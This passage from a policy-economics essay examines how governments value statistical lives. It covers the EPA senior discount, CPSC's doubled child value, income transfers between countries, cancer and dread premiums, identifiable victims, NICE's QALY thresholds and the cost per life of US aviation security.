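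EPA reached that figure in three steps. It first dropped the 21 wage studies behind its usual VSL and kept the five surveys, which reduced the value to $3.7 million. It then applied a 37% "senior discount" for people over 70, which reduced their value to $2.3 million. Finally, it assumed that most people who die from air pollution would otherwise have lived only five more years, and it counted just those years.

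The factor of 0.63 came from British survey research published in 1989 by the economist Michael Jones-Lee. It suggested that a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old for the same cut in risk. In his 1993 results, the figure was 92%. EPA chose the lower figure to show the largest effect age might have, which is reasonable in a sensitivity test but a poor basis for policy.

In the last step, EPA spread the $2.3 million for older people over an assumed ten remaining years and the $3.7 million for younger people over 35, so it valued a year of life at $258,000 for the older group and $163,000 for the younger. Since EPA assumed that both would lose five years, it oddly placed a higher value on the older person's death. For most causes of death, its values for 2010 were $1.4 million at 65 and over and $0.88 million below that age.

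Few protesters can have known this, but they had a point. Without the discount, older people's deaths would have counted for even more, and those deaths made up about three-quarters of the total that Clear Skies was supposed to prevent. The alternative estimate put the benefits at $11 billion, barely twice the cost, instead of $93 billion. But most of that drop occurred because EPA had also left out deaths from long-term exposure, discarded the wage studies and counted only a few years of life per death. Removing only the discount would have raised the estimate to $17.5 billion at most.

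The dispute arose while EPA was touring six cities in April and May 2003 to hear from older Americans about environmental health. At the Los Angeles session, demonstrators wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Graham, who had promoted the method as head of OIRA, replied that recent rules valued each year of an older person's life at $273,000, compared with $172,000 for people under 65.

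The defence didn't work. On 7 May, the day of the last session, EPA head Christine Todd Whitman said the agency would "not, I repeat, not, use an age-adjusted analysis in decision making". The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003) includes a letter in which Senator Joe Lieberman quoted her and demanded that Graham renounce the method too. Graham had been insisting that the general approach was valid.

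On 30 May Graham told agencies to use the same VSL for people of all ages. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) quotes his memo and explains how weak the evidence for adjusting by age had become. A survey by Resources for the Future had not found the British pattern in the United States, and Jones-Lee himself said he wouldn't defend the figure, which came from a 1982 survey. The White House budget office then told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age, in a passage that EPA's *Public Listening Sessions* reproduces. Graham still wanted analysts to report results in life-years alongside the usual results, with a higher VSLY for older people.

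The evidence supported the retreat, though it took a protest to bring it about. But EPA later applied a larger discount for age under a different name. According to Kniesner and Viscusi, its 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases divided an average VSL of $12.6 million by the years a 40-year-old has left, without discounting future years, and then multiplied the result by the years each victim would lose. They calculate that this values a death at 70 at $4.8 million and a death at 80 at $2.8 million, or 62% and 78% below the average. They think the method badly undervalues older people because it ignores both discounting and the evidence that the VSLY rises with age.

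### Double values for children

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household products such as cots, toys and window blinds, and many of the deaths it tries to prevent are children's. In April 2024 it adopted HHS's VSL of $13.0 million for adults and doubled it to $26.0 million for children. CPSC (2024) argued that a uniform VSL systematically undervalues rules that protect children. It relied on research reviews that had identified five survey studies, in which the value for a child was between 1.2 and 2.9 times the value for an adult, a range with a midpoint of roughly two.

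CPSC had previously used such ratios only in sensitivity tests, but it would now use the doubled value in its main estimate of benefits. Of the eight public comments on the draft, five supported treating children differently, but only three of them endorsed doubling. One of the five came from Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the reviews. She warned that the right ratio was uncertain and suggested alternatives that would change more gradually with age.

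CPSC withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one VSL for all ages. In the Federal Register (2026), it gave four grounds:

- Other federal agencies don't use a separate value for children.
- The evidence was too thin. It came from a handful of surveys, half of them outside the United States, and none concerned the kinds of product that CPSC regulates.
- The cut-off was arbitrary, since a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday.
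- Courts might strike down rules that relied on the doubled value.

The second ground is the most convincing, because the survey results are so mixed. The objection to the cut-off is also fair, although a value that declined gradually through childhood would have addressed it. The first ground is weaker, because other agencies could be wrong too, and few of them make so many rules mainly for children. For the fourth, CPSC cited a 2023 case in which a federal court overturned its rule on window-blind cords, but the passage it quoted is about arithmetic mistakes. The notice also describes the doubling as part of a sensitivity analysis, which understates what the agency had adopted in 2024.

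Counting life-years wouldn't have justified the figure of $26 million. As the table above shows, a newborn's value is about twice a 40-year-old's only if the analyst doesn't discount at all. At a 3% discount rate, it is about a third higher. To support doubling the value, CPSC needed evidence that people care more about a child's death for reasons besides the number of years lost. Many people surely do, but nobody has measured the difference well.

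Doubling the VSL for children also probably wouldn't have changed many decisions. Kniesner and Viscusi, who opposed doubling, calculate that CPSC would have had to triple the VSL for the benefits of its rule on window-blind cords to exceed the costs. Even doubling the VSL for every victim, adults included, would have justified NHTSA's rear-view cameras only at the agency's lowest cost estimate.

### Carrying a VSL from one country to another

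Most countries have few reliable studies of their own, so analysts often borrow a VSL from a richer country and adjust it for income. Economists call this benefit transfer. To get from country A to country B, they calculate

VSL_B = VSL_A × (income_B / income_A)^*e*

where *e* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose A is the United States, with a VSL of $14 million, and people in B have a tenth of the income.

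| Income elasticity | VSL in country B |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | $3.9 million |
| 1 | $1.4 million |
| 1.5 | $0.44 million |

At an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income in both countries. If the elasticity is above 1, people in the poorer country would give up a smaller share of their income for the same cut in risk, perhaps because they spend nearly all of it on food and shelter.

Economists disagree about the elasticity, and the choice changes the answer ninefold in this example. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys from around the world and finds an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Other research supports elasticities above 1 for poor countries, but these can give implausible results. If people earn $300 a year in one country and $60,000 in the United States, an elasticity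 of 1.5 gives the poorer country a VSL of about $5,000. That is less than the value of forty years of income there, which is nearly $7,000 at a 3% discount rate, and in theory people should value their lives at more than the income they would lose by dying.

In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) used an American wage-based VSL to estimate values for 189 countries. The estimates average $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. Individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

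These figures are less precise than they look because they carry over any error in the American estimate and assume that people in different countries would pay the same for the same reduction in risk if they had the same income. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, also recommend transferring a VSL where local evidence is lacking, but they want every analyst to repeat the calculation with a standard set of alternative values and check whether the conclusion changes. Bojke, Costa-Font and colleagues have built on this guidance to produce an interim method for the member states of the World Health Organization.

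Among rich countries, the values governments use don't follow income closely. New Zealand's transport agency adopted NZ$12.5 million in 2021 prices (nearly US$9 million at the time). Australia is richer, but its Office of Impact Analysis recommended only A$5.7 million in 2024 dollars (a little under US$4 million). Britain's transport department has recently used a little over £2 million (roughly US$3 million), while scaling the American figure by income at an elasticity of 1 would give Britain about US$8 million. Much of that gap probably comes from the evidence each government chose, since Britain relies on surveys and the United States mostly on wage data.

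### Willingness to pay or equal worth

Lower values for poor countries caused a dispute in 1995 at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. A draft chapter on the costs of warming drew on studies that valued a death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Campaigners and delegates from developing countries were outraged. The chapter's economists, led by David Pearce, refused to change it. But governments approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

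If warming kills one person in a rich country and ten in a poor one, the damage is $3 million at the unequal values and $16.5 million if every death counts as $1.5 million. A government that used the lower total would do much less to cut its emissions.

Pearce's defenders could reply that the lower figure measures how much money people have, not how much their lives matter. If a dollar's worth to someone is inversely proportional to their income, then $150,000 matters as much to a person with a tenth of the income as $1.5 million does to the richer person. But this reply works only if analysts weight dollars this way. If they add up unweighted dollars, they treat ten deaths in a poor country as equal to one in a rich country.

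Who pays seems to matter most, as it does for Sunstein's rich and poor Americans. Suppose a safety measure in country B would cost its own citizens $5 million per life saved. It would pass a cost-benefit test at the American VSL of $14 million, but at an elasticity of 1 the people it protects would be willing to pay only $1.4 million per life saved. Imposing the American value might even cause deaths if they had to give up medical care to pay for the measure.

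None of this applies when a rich country's emissions kill people in a poor one. The victims aren't buying safety with their own money, so their ability to pay is a bad measure of the harm. EPA acknowledged in its Clear Skies analysis that using willingness to pay treats the existing distribution of income as appropriate. That is hard to accept when rich people impose a risk on poor people. The case for valuing every death equally is much stronger for such harms.

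Governments rarely apply the income formula to their own citizens. At an elasticity of 1, people in a suburb where earnings average $120,000 would have four times the VSL of people in a district where they average $30,000, and a transport department would have reason to put crash barriers in the suburb first. EPA's main Clear Skies estimate used the same VSL for richer and poorer Americans.

Yet HHS does use an income elasticity of 1 to compare Americans living at different times. It raises the VSL from $13.6 million for 2025 to $15.0 million for 2034, before inflation, because it expects Americans to be richer by then. If higher income justifies a higher VSL for later Americans, income must also be relevant to the VSL of Americans alive today. The better defence of a single national value is that citizens share a public budget and have an equal claim to the protection it buys. People in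 different countries don't share a budget, so poor countries should be able to set their own VSLs when they spend their own money, but this doesn't justify a rich country using a lower VSL for foreigners it kills.

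## Whether cancer, dread, mass death and known victims justify a higher price

Defenders of unequal spending cite how the victims would die more often than their age or income. Some victims would die slowly from cancer, in a way they particularly fear, or alongside many others. Defenders also cite cases where the public knows the victims' names and faces. Any of these might be a good reason to pay more to prevent a death, but the extra value has to be large enough to account for the differences in cost. Researchers have tried to measure how much more people would pay.

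### Cancer

A death from cancer differs from a death in a car crash in at least three ways. The victim is usually ill for months or years first. Many people find cancer especially frightening, a fear researchers call dread. And if a pollutant causes the cancer, death usually comes long after the exposure. Illness and dread should raise what people will pay to avoid the risk, while delay should generally lower it. If a survey doesn't separate these three effects, its estimate applies only to cancers with the same illness and delay.

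In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doubled its usual £1 million value of preventing a death when the death was from cancer. Some of the support for this came from a 1982 survey. Interviewers asked people whether they would rather prevent 100 deaths in the next year from cancer, heart disease or car crashes, and how much they would contribute. According to Hammitt and Liu (2003), in *Effects of Disease Type and Latency on the Value of Mortality Risk*, 76% chose cancer, and the average contributions imply a value for preventing cancer deaths more than three times as high as for car crashes. McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, put the ratio from the same research at almost two. Because the survey only asked about deaths within a year, neither ratio shows what people would pay to avoid a carcinogen that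 takes 20 years to kill.

The £1 million figure was also uncertain. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, say that researchers told the government in the late 1990s that any value from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would fit their survey results. The transport department took the midpoint, and HSE doubled it.

In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2010), a draft paper for EPA's outside advisers, agency staff suggested a smaller premium, with a cancer death worth perhaps up to 50% more than an immediate accidental death. The advisers liked the idea of using different values for different risks, but thought the 50% figure needed more work before anyone applied it. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011) points out that the figure was roughly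 the average from nine studies, which covered different cancers and compared them with different risks. Six of the nine found values between a 15% discount and a 30% premium. One found that people would pay three times as much to avoid cancer, which is a premium of 200%, and EPA had misreported this result. Even if the other eight studies had found no premium, this result alone would have made the average about 22%.

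EPA didn't adopt the cancer premium. According to *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population*, regulatory agencies' standard practice is to apply the ordinary VSL to cancer deaths.

The advisers agreed with EPA that a study is useful for this purpose only if it compares cancer with another risk directly, because estimates from separate studies differ for too many other reasons. Hammitt and Liu had made such a comparison in Taiwan in 2001. Interviewers telephoned 1,248 people with earned income and asked whether they would pay a given monthly sum to protect their household from pollution that would cause a fatal lung or liver disease. The disease was cancer in some versions of the question and not in others, and symptoms would begin either within a few months or after about 20 years. Every version described the same symptoms and two to three years of illness,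 so a premium for cancer could not come from people expecting a worse illness than the one described.

Survey respondents would pay about a third more to avoid a disease if it was cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A different statistical model gave a significant premium of 57%. A 20-year delay reduced what people would pay by about a quarter, or roughly 1.5% a year. They would pay twice as much to avoid the lung disease as the liver disease, a larger difference than either cancer or delay made. This may have had little to do with the organs, because the lung disease came from dirty air, the liver disease came from contaminated water, and people would have paid for protection in different ways. Respondents also offered much less than four times as much for a risk reduction four times as large, which is a common weakness in such surveys.

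In *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014) surveyed a large, nationally representative American sample about cancers that would appear ten years after exposure. They valued a case at $10.85 million, 21% more than the median VSL for sudden deaths. They note that this premium is smaller than those proposed in Britain and the United States.

### Separating dread from illness and delay

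With funding from HSE, McDonald and colleagues set out to measure illness, dread and delay separately. In January 2012 they interviewed 157 Newcastle residents aged 30 to 50. They asked them to choose between a higher risk of dying from cancer and a higher risk of dying on the road, rather than asking about money. Someone who is indifferent between an extra risk of 50 in 60 million from cancer and an extra risk of 100 in 60 million on the road considers the cancer death twice as bad.

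They assumed that

value of a cancer death / value of a road death = (1 + *x*) / (1 + *r*)^*d*

where *x* is the premium for cancer, including a year of illness, *r* is the yearly rate at which people discount later deaths, and *d* is the number of years by which the cancer death comes after the road death.

When a cancer death and a road death would come at the same time, and the cancer death would follow a year of illness, people on average considered the cancer death more than nine times as bad. When both deaths would follow only one to two weeks of illness, the ratio was 0.94, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the word "cancer" made no measurable difference by itself. People gave much less weight to later cancer deaths. They considered one ten years away about as bad as a road death in the next year or two, and one 25 years away only 0.28 times as bad.

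McDonald and colleagues used two of these delayed comparisons to calculate a premium of 43% and an annual discount rate of 7.4%. The table compares what these figures imply for longer delays with what HSE's doubling implies at a 3% discount rate.

| Years by which the cancer death comes later | 43% premium, 7.4% discount rate | Doubling, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.49 |
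| 20 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The 43% premium disappears after about five years, and the doubling after about 23 years. A regulator who applies a cancer premium and also discounts for delay can easily end up valuing a cancer death below a road death when the carcinogen takes decades to kill.

The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The same people's answers implied a ninefold premium when researchers asked about it directly, but a 43% premium when researchers inferred it from the delayed comparisons. More than half gave the same answer for a 10-year delay as for a 25-year delay. Even if the discount rate is exactly right, the margin of error around one of the answers runs from a 29% discount to almost a tripling. It is easier to believe the general pattern that people dislike a long illness, care less about distant deaths, and don't add much for the name of the disease.

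McDonald and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence for a doubling. Other surveys they review found anything from no premium to a tripling, and three studies of how cancer risks affect house prices found no premium. They also cite a 2012 OECD review that recommended adding the cost of the illness separately instead of raising the VSL for cancer. This seems most sensible, because a regulator can then count three years of suffering for one cancer and three weeks for another. HSE's current table of standard values, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* (updated in November 2026), gives £2.26 million for a fatal injury and has no line for cancer.

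### Dread of particular accidents

Accidents usually kill quickly, so a long illness can't explain why people would rather avoid one kind than another. In 2003, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues questioned 157 people in Newcastle, Norwich and Edinburgh about accidents and murder, again for HSE (*Dread risks*, 2006). They defined dread broadly, to include lack of control and blame as well as fear.

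They first asked people to choose between increases in two unnamed risks, knowing only how large each risk already was. Later they named the causes and asked again. Suppose someone is indifferent between equal increases in risks A and B when they are unnamed, but after learning the causes will accept an increase in A twice as large to avoid the increase in B. The researchers then say that the person dreads B twice as much as A.

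| Cause of death | Yearly deaths per 50 million people | Dread relative to a pedestrian accident |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Car accident, as driver or passenger | 1,400 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.0 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.5 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.9 |
| Rail accident | 40 | 8.7 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.8 |

An almost ninefold premium for rail deaths would come close to justifying some of the British rail spending described earlier, but the number depends heavily on how one averages the answers. The ordinary mean for rail was 14,532, because a few people gave enormous figures. It fell to 185 without the four highest and four lowest answers, and the median was 3.1. Chilton and colleagues preferred the geometric mean, which treats ratios of 2 and one-half as cancelling out and gives the figure of almost nine.

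People also cared about how large a risk already was. Of the 145 who gave usable answers, 112 tended to accept a larger increase in whichever risk was smaller to begin with. Because rail accidents are rare, this lowered the value people put on preventing rail deaths, while dread raised it. In a rough calculation from very few data points, Chilton and colleagues combined the two effects and predicted a VSL of £1.33 million for rail passengers and £1.36 million for people in cars. Dread wasn't fully offset for fires in public places, where the predicted VSL was £1.89 million.

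In standard theory, the starting risk should hardly matter at these levels. Ten extra deaths per 50 million people reduce everyone's chance of survival by practically the same amount whether the existing number of deaths is 40 or 1,400. A regulator could therefore dismiss people's sensitivity to the starting risk as a mistake and keep the dread premium, but it would then be keeping only the part of their answers that supports higher spending on trains. It's hard to see why fear should count as a real preference if sensitivity to the starting risk is only confusion.

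### One accident that kills a hundred people

Many people assume that one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that each kill one. A simple model of this sets the harm from an accident with *N* deaths at *N*^*a*. If *a* is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If *a* is 1.2, a single accident that kills 100 counts as much as about 250 separate deaths. If *a* is 2, it counts as much as 10,000, so each death in it counts 100 times as much as a death that occurs alone. Setting *a* to 2 could justify almost any difference in the cost-per-life tables.

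Surveys in Britain give little support for any value above 1. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked about the London Underground, where a fire or collision could kill many people at once. They found that preventing a death there should have a substantially higher value than preventing one on the road. But the whole premium seemed to come from passengers' lack of control, whether they had chosen the risk, and who was responsible for it, and none of it from the possibility of a large accident.

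Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found a similar result in two surveys, one face to face and one online. People valued preventing deaths caused by a railway failure more than preventing those caused by an adult's own irresponsible behaviour, and the difference was smaller if the irresponsible person was a child. They did not value preventing a death significantly more when the accident killed several people.

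British safety policy takes the size of a possible accident into account. Employers must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the Health and Safety Executive tells its staff to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit where a major accident could have severe consequences. Some regulators also set stricter numerical limits for accidents that could kill many people.

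A better argument for special treatment comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who in 1987 described accidents as signals. A train crash that kills dozens may cause little disturbance because people think they understand trains. A much smaller accident in an unfamiliar technology can frighten a whole country, because people take it as a sign that nobody has the danger under control. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had no immediate victims, yet it led to stricter regulation and helped turn the American public against nuclear power.

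This reaction can be rational. Suppose people are 99% sure that a new kind of plant has a 1 in a million chance of a serious accident each year, and think there is a 1% chance that the engineers are wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. If the first plant has an accident in its first year, they should now be about 91% sure that the engineers were wrong, and should raise their estimate of the risk at every other plant of the same design.

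A higher value of a statistical life (VSL) is a poor way to account for the harm an accident does beyond the deaths it causes. Three Mile Island killed no one, and zero deaths multiplied by any VSL is zero. The harm consists of future accidents that now look more likely, lost confidence, and the cost of shutting down or rebuilding other plants. An analyst can estimate these and add them to the value of any lives lost, as Ramsberg and Graham recommended for the social disruption that follows a catastrophe. Raising the VSL as well would count the same harm twice.

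The same reasoning applies if an accident destroys a village or leaves a region without doctors, since the survivors lose something beyond the people who died. The surveys also concern transport accidents, so they don't show how much worse it would be to lose millions of people at once, when the society that would normally care for the injured and rebuild might not survive.

### Victims with names

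In his 1968 essay on statistical lives, Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would send her many small donations, he wrote. But if people heard that without a new sales tax hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die, hardly anyone would mourn or offer money.

We know who the girl is, and she will certainly die without help, while each hospital patient is unidentified and faces only a small extra risk. Wolff separates identity from certainty by adding a third kind of case, an anonymous life. Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from a hazard. There is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that more than one does. In the anonymous case, exactly one of the million is certain to die, but nobody knows who, and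 each person's chance of death is still one in a million.

The psychologists Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested four possible explanations for Schelling's contrast in *Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect* (1997). People might care more about known victims because:

- their stories are more vivid;
- their deaths are certain instead of merely probable;
- people judge the decision after the danger has struck instead of before;
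- rescuing them saves a large share of the people in danger.

In two studies, the best-supported explanation for favoring known victims was that people respond to the share of those at risk who are saved. Saving the only trapped miner seems a complete success, while saving one driver out of thousands seems to make little difference, even though one person lives in each case.

The effect is a bad guide for regulation because the size of the group depends on how somebody describes it. A rule that would save five of the ten workers who handle a solvent at one factory would save half of that group but only a tiny fraction of all factory workers. The five workers' lives are worth the same under either description.

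Later experiments mostly measured donations to charity. In one from 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave roughly twice as much after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the research in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a much smaller effect. The average correlation was 0.05, which means that knowing who the victim is explains about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found practically no effect. None of these experiments measured what people would pay to reduce a risk of death, so regulators can't use them to set a premium on the VSL.

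A weak effect in experiments doesn't settle whether governments ought to favour known victims. One argument for favouring them is that someone facing certain death has more at stake than any one of a million people facing a tiny risk. Another is that leaving a trapped miner to die when rescuers could reach them betrays a relationship that people rely on. If companies and governments did this, people might stop trusting them to help in an emergency.

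The case against paying more to save known victims is that people whose names we don't know die too. Suppose a mine employs 10,000 people, and one of them gets trapped each year. The company can spend £10 million a year on rescues, which would save that miner, or on better roof supports, which would prevent five other deaths. The supports would cut each miner's yearly risk of death by 5 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for rescues. A miner choosing between the policies without knowing who would get trapped would have good reason to choose the supports.

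That seems right to me when the company is setting its budget. It is much less convincing once a miner is trapped and rescuers are at the shaft, because the miners may also have agreed to rescue one another. A government could reasonably keep some money for rescues while giving no extra weight to known victims when it writes rules.

Most safety rules protect people whom nobody can identify in advance. The rear-view camera rule followed a campaign over children who had already died, but the children it protects are as unknown as the people automatic brakes will save, so they have no stronger claim to protection.

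### How much of the spread these premiums could explain

Among the rules in Morrall's first table that agencies had issued, the most expensive cost about a thousand times as much per life saved as the least expensive. If the deaths it prevents deserve twice the usual value, a 500-fold difference remains. If they deserve three times the usual value, the difference is still about 330-fold. Premiums multiply if several apply to the same death, but it would take ten doublings to reach a thousand, and the evidence supports at most one or two.

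Correcting for discounting narrows Morrall's range to between 75 and 180 times, which makes the premiums matter more. The range falls to between 38 and 90 times if a premium doubles the value of a life, and to between 25 and 60 times if it triples that value.

A cancer premium could explain a substantial part of the typical gap between cancer rules and safety rules. If the cancers came 30 years later and were not discounted for that delay, Morrall's median cancer rule cost only about four times as much per life saved as his median safety rule. A premium that doubled the value of preventing a cancer death would then explain half of that gap, and one that tripled it would explain most of it. But people in the surveys did discount for delay. At Hammitt and Liu's rate of 1.5% a year, the cancer rule costs nearly seven times as much, and their premium of a third reduces that ratio to about five.

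Rear-view cameras are harder to defend in this way, because cameras and automatic brakes both prevent sudden deaths on the road. Even if every death prevented by cameras counted double, cameras would still cost fifteen to twenty times as much as the brakes for the same benefit.

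## Health care and counterterrorism: two extremes of public spending per life

Governments also pay to save lives outside safety regulation. Britain's health service usually refuses new medicines that cost much more than £35,000 for each year of healthy life they add, which is far below what Britain will pay for safety rules. The United States has spent about $1 billion a year on armed guards for passenger planes, at an estimated $180 million per life saved, which is far above what it will pay for safety rules.

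### The price of a healthy year

Health economists count benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life weighted by health, so four extra years at half of full health count as two QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, and it begins by calculating

cost per QALY = extra cost of the new treatment / extra QALYs it provides

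A medicine that costs £60,000 more than existing care and adds two QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. NICE compares this figure with a threshold range, which rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, attributes the increase to a pharmaceuticals arrangement with the United States. NICE already recommended about 70 medicines a year, 91% of those it evaluated, and expects to recommend three to five more. Its threshold for ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000.

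The British government values health more highly when it appraises its own policies. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) reports that the health department used the Treasury's figure of £70,000 per QALY, in 2020–21 prices, to assess raising the legal age for buying tobacco. The department put the health benefits at £417 million. At £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range at the time, they would have been worth about £179 million.

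The gap is wider in the United States. For rules taking effect in 2025, Kearsley values a QALY at $717,000, with a range of $335,000 to $1.09 million. The $717,000 figure is the VSL divided by a 40-year-old's remaining QALYs, which come to 18.9 at a 3% discount rate. At 7%, the value rises to $1.175 million. But the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private body that assesses new drugs, generally treats $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY as a reasonable price. Congress has barred Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. One objection to such thresholds is that they give less weight to an extra year of life if the patient is disabled.

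### Why a health service might pay less

The main defence of the gap is that the two kinds of figure measure different things. A VSL, or a QALY value derived from one, measures how much other consumption people would give up for better health. A health service with a fixed budget needs a figure that reflects the treatment other patients will lose if it buys a new medicine. Siverskog and Henriksson (2019), in *Estimating the marginal cost of a life year*, call the first a demand-side threshold and the second a supply-side threshold.

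If existing services produce one QALY for every *k* pounds, a medicine that costs *C* and provides *Q* QALYs changes the population's health by

net QALYs = *Q* − *C*/*k*

*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) puts *k*, the amount the NHS spends to produce one more QALY, at about £13,000. Paying £70,000 for one QALY would then displace 5.4 QALYs elsewhere, a net loss to patients of 4.4. The NHS can therefore be right to refuse a medicine even when it costs less than people think its benefit is worth.

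*k* is hard to estimate because governments give more money to areas where people are sicker, which can make health spending look useless or even harmful. Economists therefore look for something that affects an area's spending but has no other link to its death rate. The English and Australian studies used the share of residents who provide unpaid care, among other things. This works only if places with many carers aren't unusually sick or healthy for some other reason, which is hard to verify.

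Siverskog and Henriksson used differences between Swedish regions to estimate that an extra year of life cost about SEK 370,000, or €39,000. They had first tried national trends, but couldn't separate the effect of spending on health from the effect of health on spending. They stress that the estimate is uncertain, and it isn't directly comparable with a cost per QALY. An English estimate for cancer care rose from about £13,000 per life-year to £19,000 per QALY when researchers adjusted it for patients' quality of life.

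The defence justifies a threshold even lower than NICE's. According to the UK government's *Impact assessment NICE regulations cost effectiveness threshold*, the old range reflected NICE's past decisions and was a compromise between affordability and access. If other patients lose one QALY for every £13,000 diverted from their care, a medicine at the new upper limit of £35,000 per QALY takes 2.7 QALYs from them for each one it provides. The government says the threshold should now reflect more than health economics, including its plans for the life sciences industry. That may be a legitimate aim, but other patients will lose care as a result unless the NHS gets more money.

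Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that diverting £1 billion a year to new medicines would cause about 4,500 extra deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs, which implies that the NHS produces a QALY for about £8,300. At their own figure of £13,000 per QALY, the loss would still be about 77,000 QALYs. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the drug industry's more favourable estimate, but that estimate counts patients who might benefit from new medicines and leaves out those who will lose treatment.

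*Beyond the Margin* (2026) estimates that the average cost of a QALY in the NHS is above £35,000, even on generous assumptions about how much of the country's health the NHS produces. If the NHS funded its most cost-effective care first, the average would be lower than the cost of the last QALY. The average may be so high because some care is inefficient, or because some preserves the dignity of people whose health can't improve much. But a new medicine displaces only some existing care, so NICE still needs to know how productive that care is.

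### Why moving money could still save lives

The opportunity-cost defence assumes a fixed health budget. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £13,000 and people value it at £70,000, the defence explains why NICE should be strict, but it also suggests that the NHS should have more money.

The UK health department itself makes a similar calculation in *Proposed 2026 changes to statutory scheme for branded medicines pricing*. It converts lost NHS income into lost QALYs, then multiplies them by the amount society would pay for each. With the figures above, £1 million of lost income means a loss of 77 QALYs, worth about £5.4 million.

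HSE values preventing a fatal injury at £2.26 million, which would buy about 174 QALYs in the NHS. On Kearsley's American figures, a 40-year-old who dies loses about 32 QALYs, without discounting. If a safety measure costs £2.26 million per death prevented, the NHS could produce more than five times as much health with the same money. Even if a QALY in the NHS costs twice the estimate, the NHS could produce nearly three times as much.

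But this money is hard to move. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) explains that the government sets most departmental budgets before officials choose between individual projects. And because companies and their customers pay for most safety rules, dropping a rule gives the NHS no money unless the government taxes the savings. Moving money between safety and health care is a decision for ministers and Parliament, not for NICE or the safety regulator.

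The Institute of Medicine's *Valuing Health for Regulatory Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006) recommends that US regulators report costs per QALY as well as per death prevented. It also warns that comparing very different measures this way can mislead if analysts don't show which benefits they left out and who receives them. But a safety rule's missing benefits would have to be very large to close a fivefold gap.

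### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. It also expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights, from 33 marshals to several thousand. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated what each measure cost per life saved in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008).

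They assumed that without the new security, terrorists would repeat the 2001 attacks once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They also assumed that checks before boarding would prevent half of these deaths. They divided the other half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, cockpit doors, and marshals, so each would prevent 16.7% of the deaths if present on every flight. But they assumed marshals would be on only a tenth of the flights that terrorists target, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67%.

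The doors cost about $40 million a year and would save 50 lives, or $800,000 per life. The marshals cost about $900 million, including the seats airlines have to give them, and would save five lives, or $180 million per life.

The equal split is little more than a guess, so Stewart and Mueller tried other assumptions.

| Assumption | Doors, cost per life | Marshals, cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $0.8 million | $180 million |
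| Checks before boarding prevent 80% of deaths | $2 million | $450 million |
| Checks before boarding prevent none | $0.4 million | $90 million |
| Passengers and crew never resist | $0.5 million | $120 million |
| Marshals are the only measure that works | Not applicable | $30 million |

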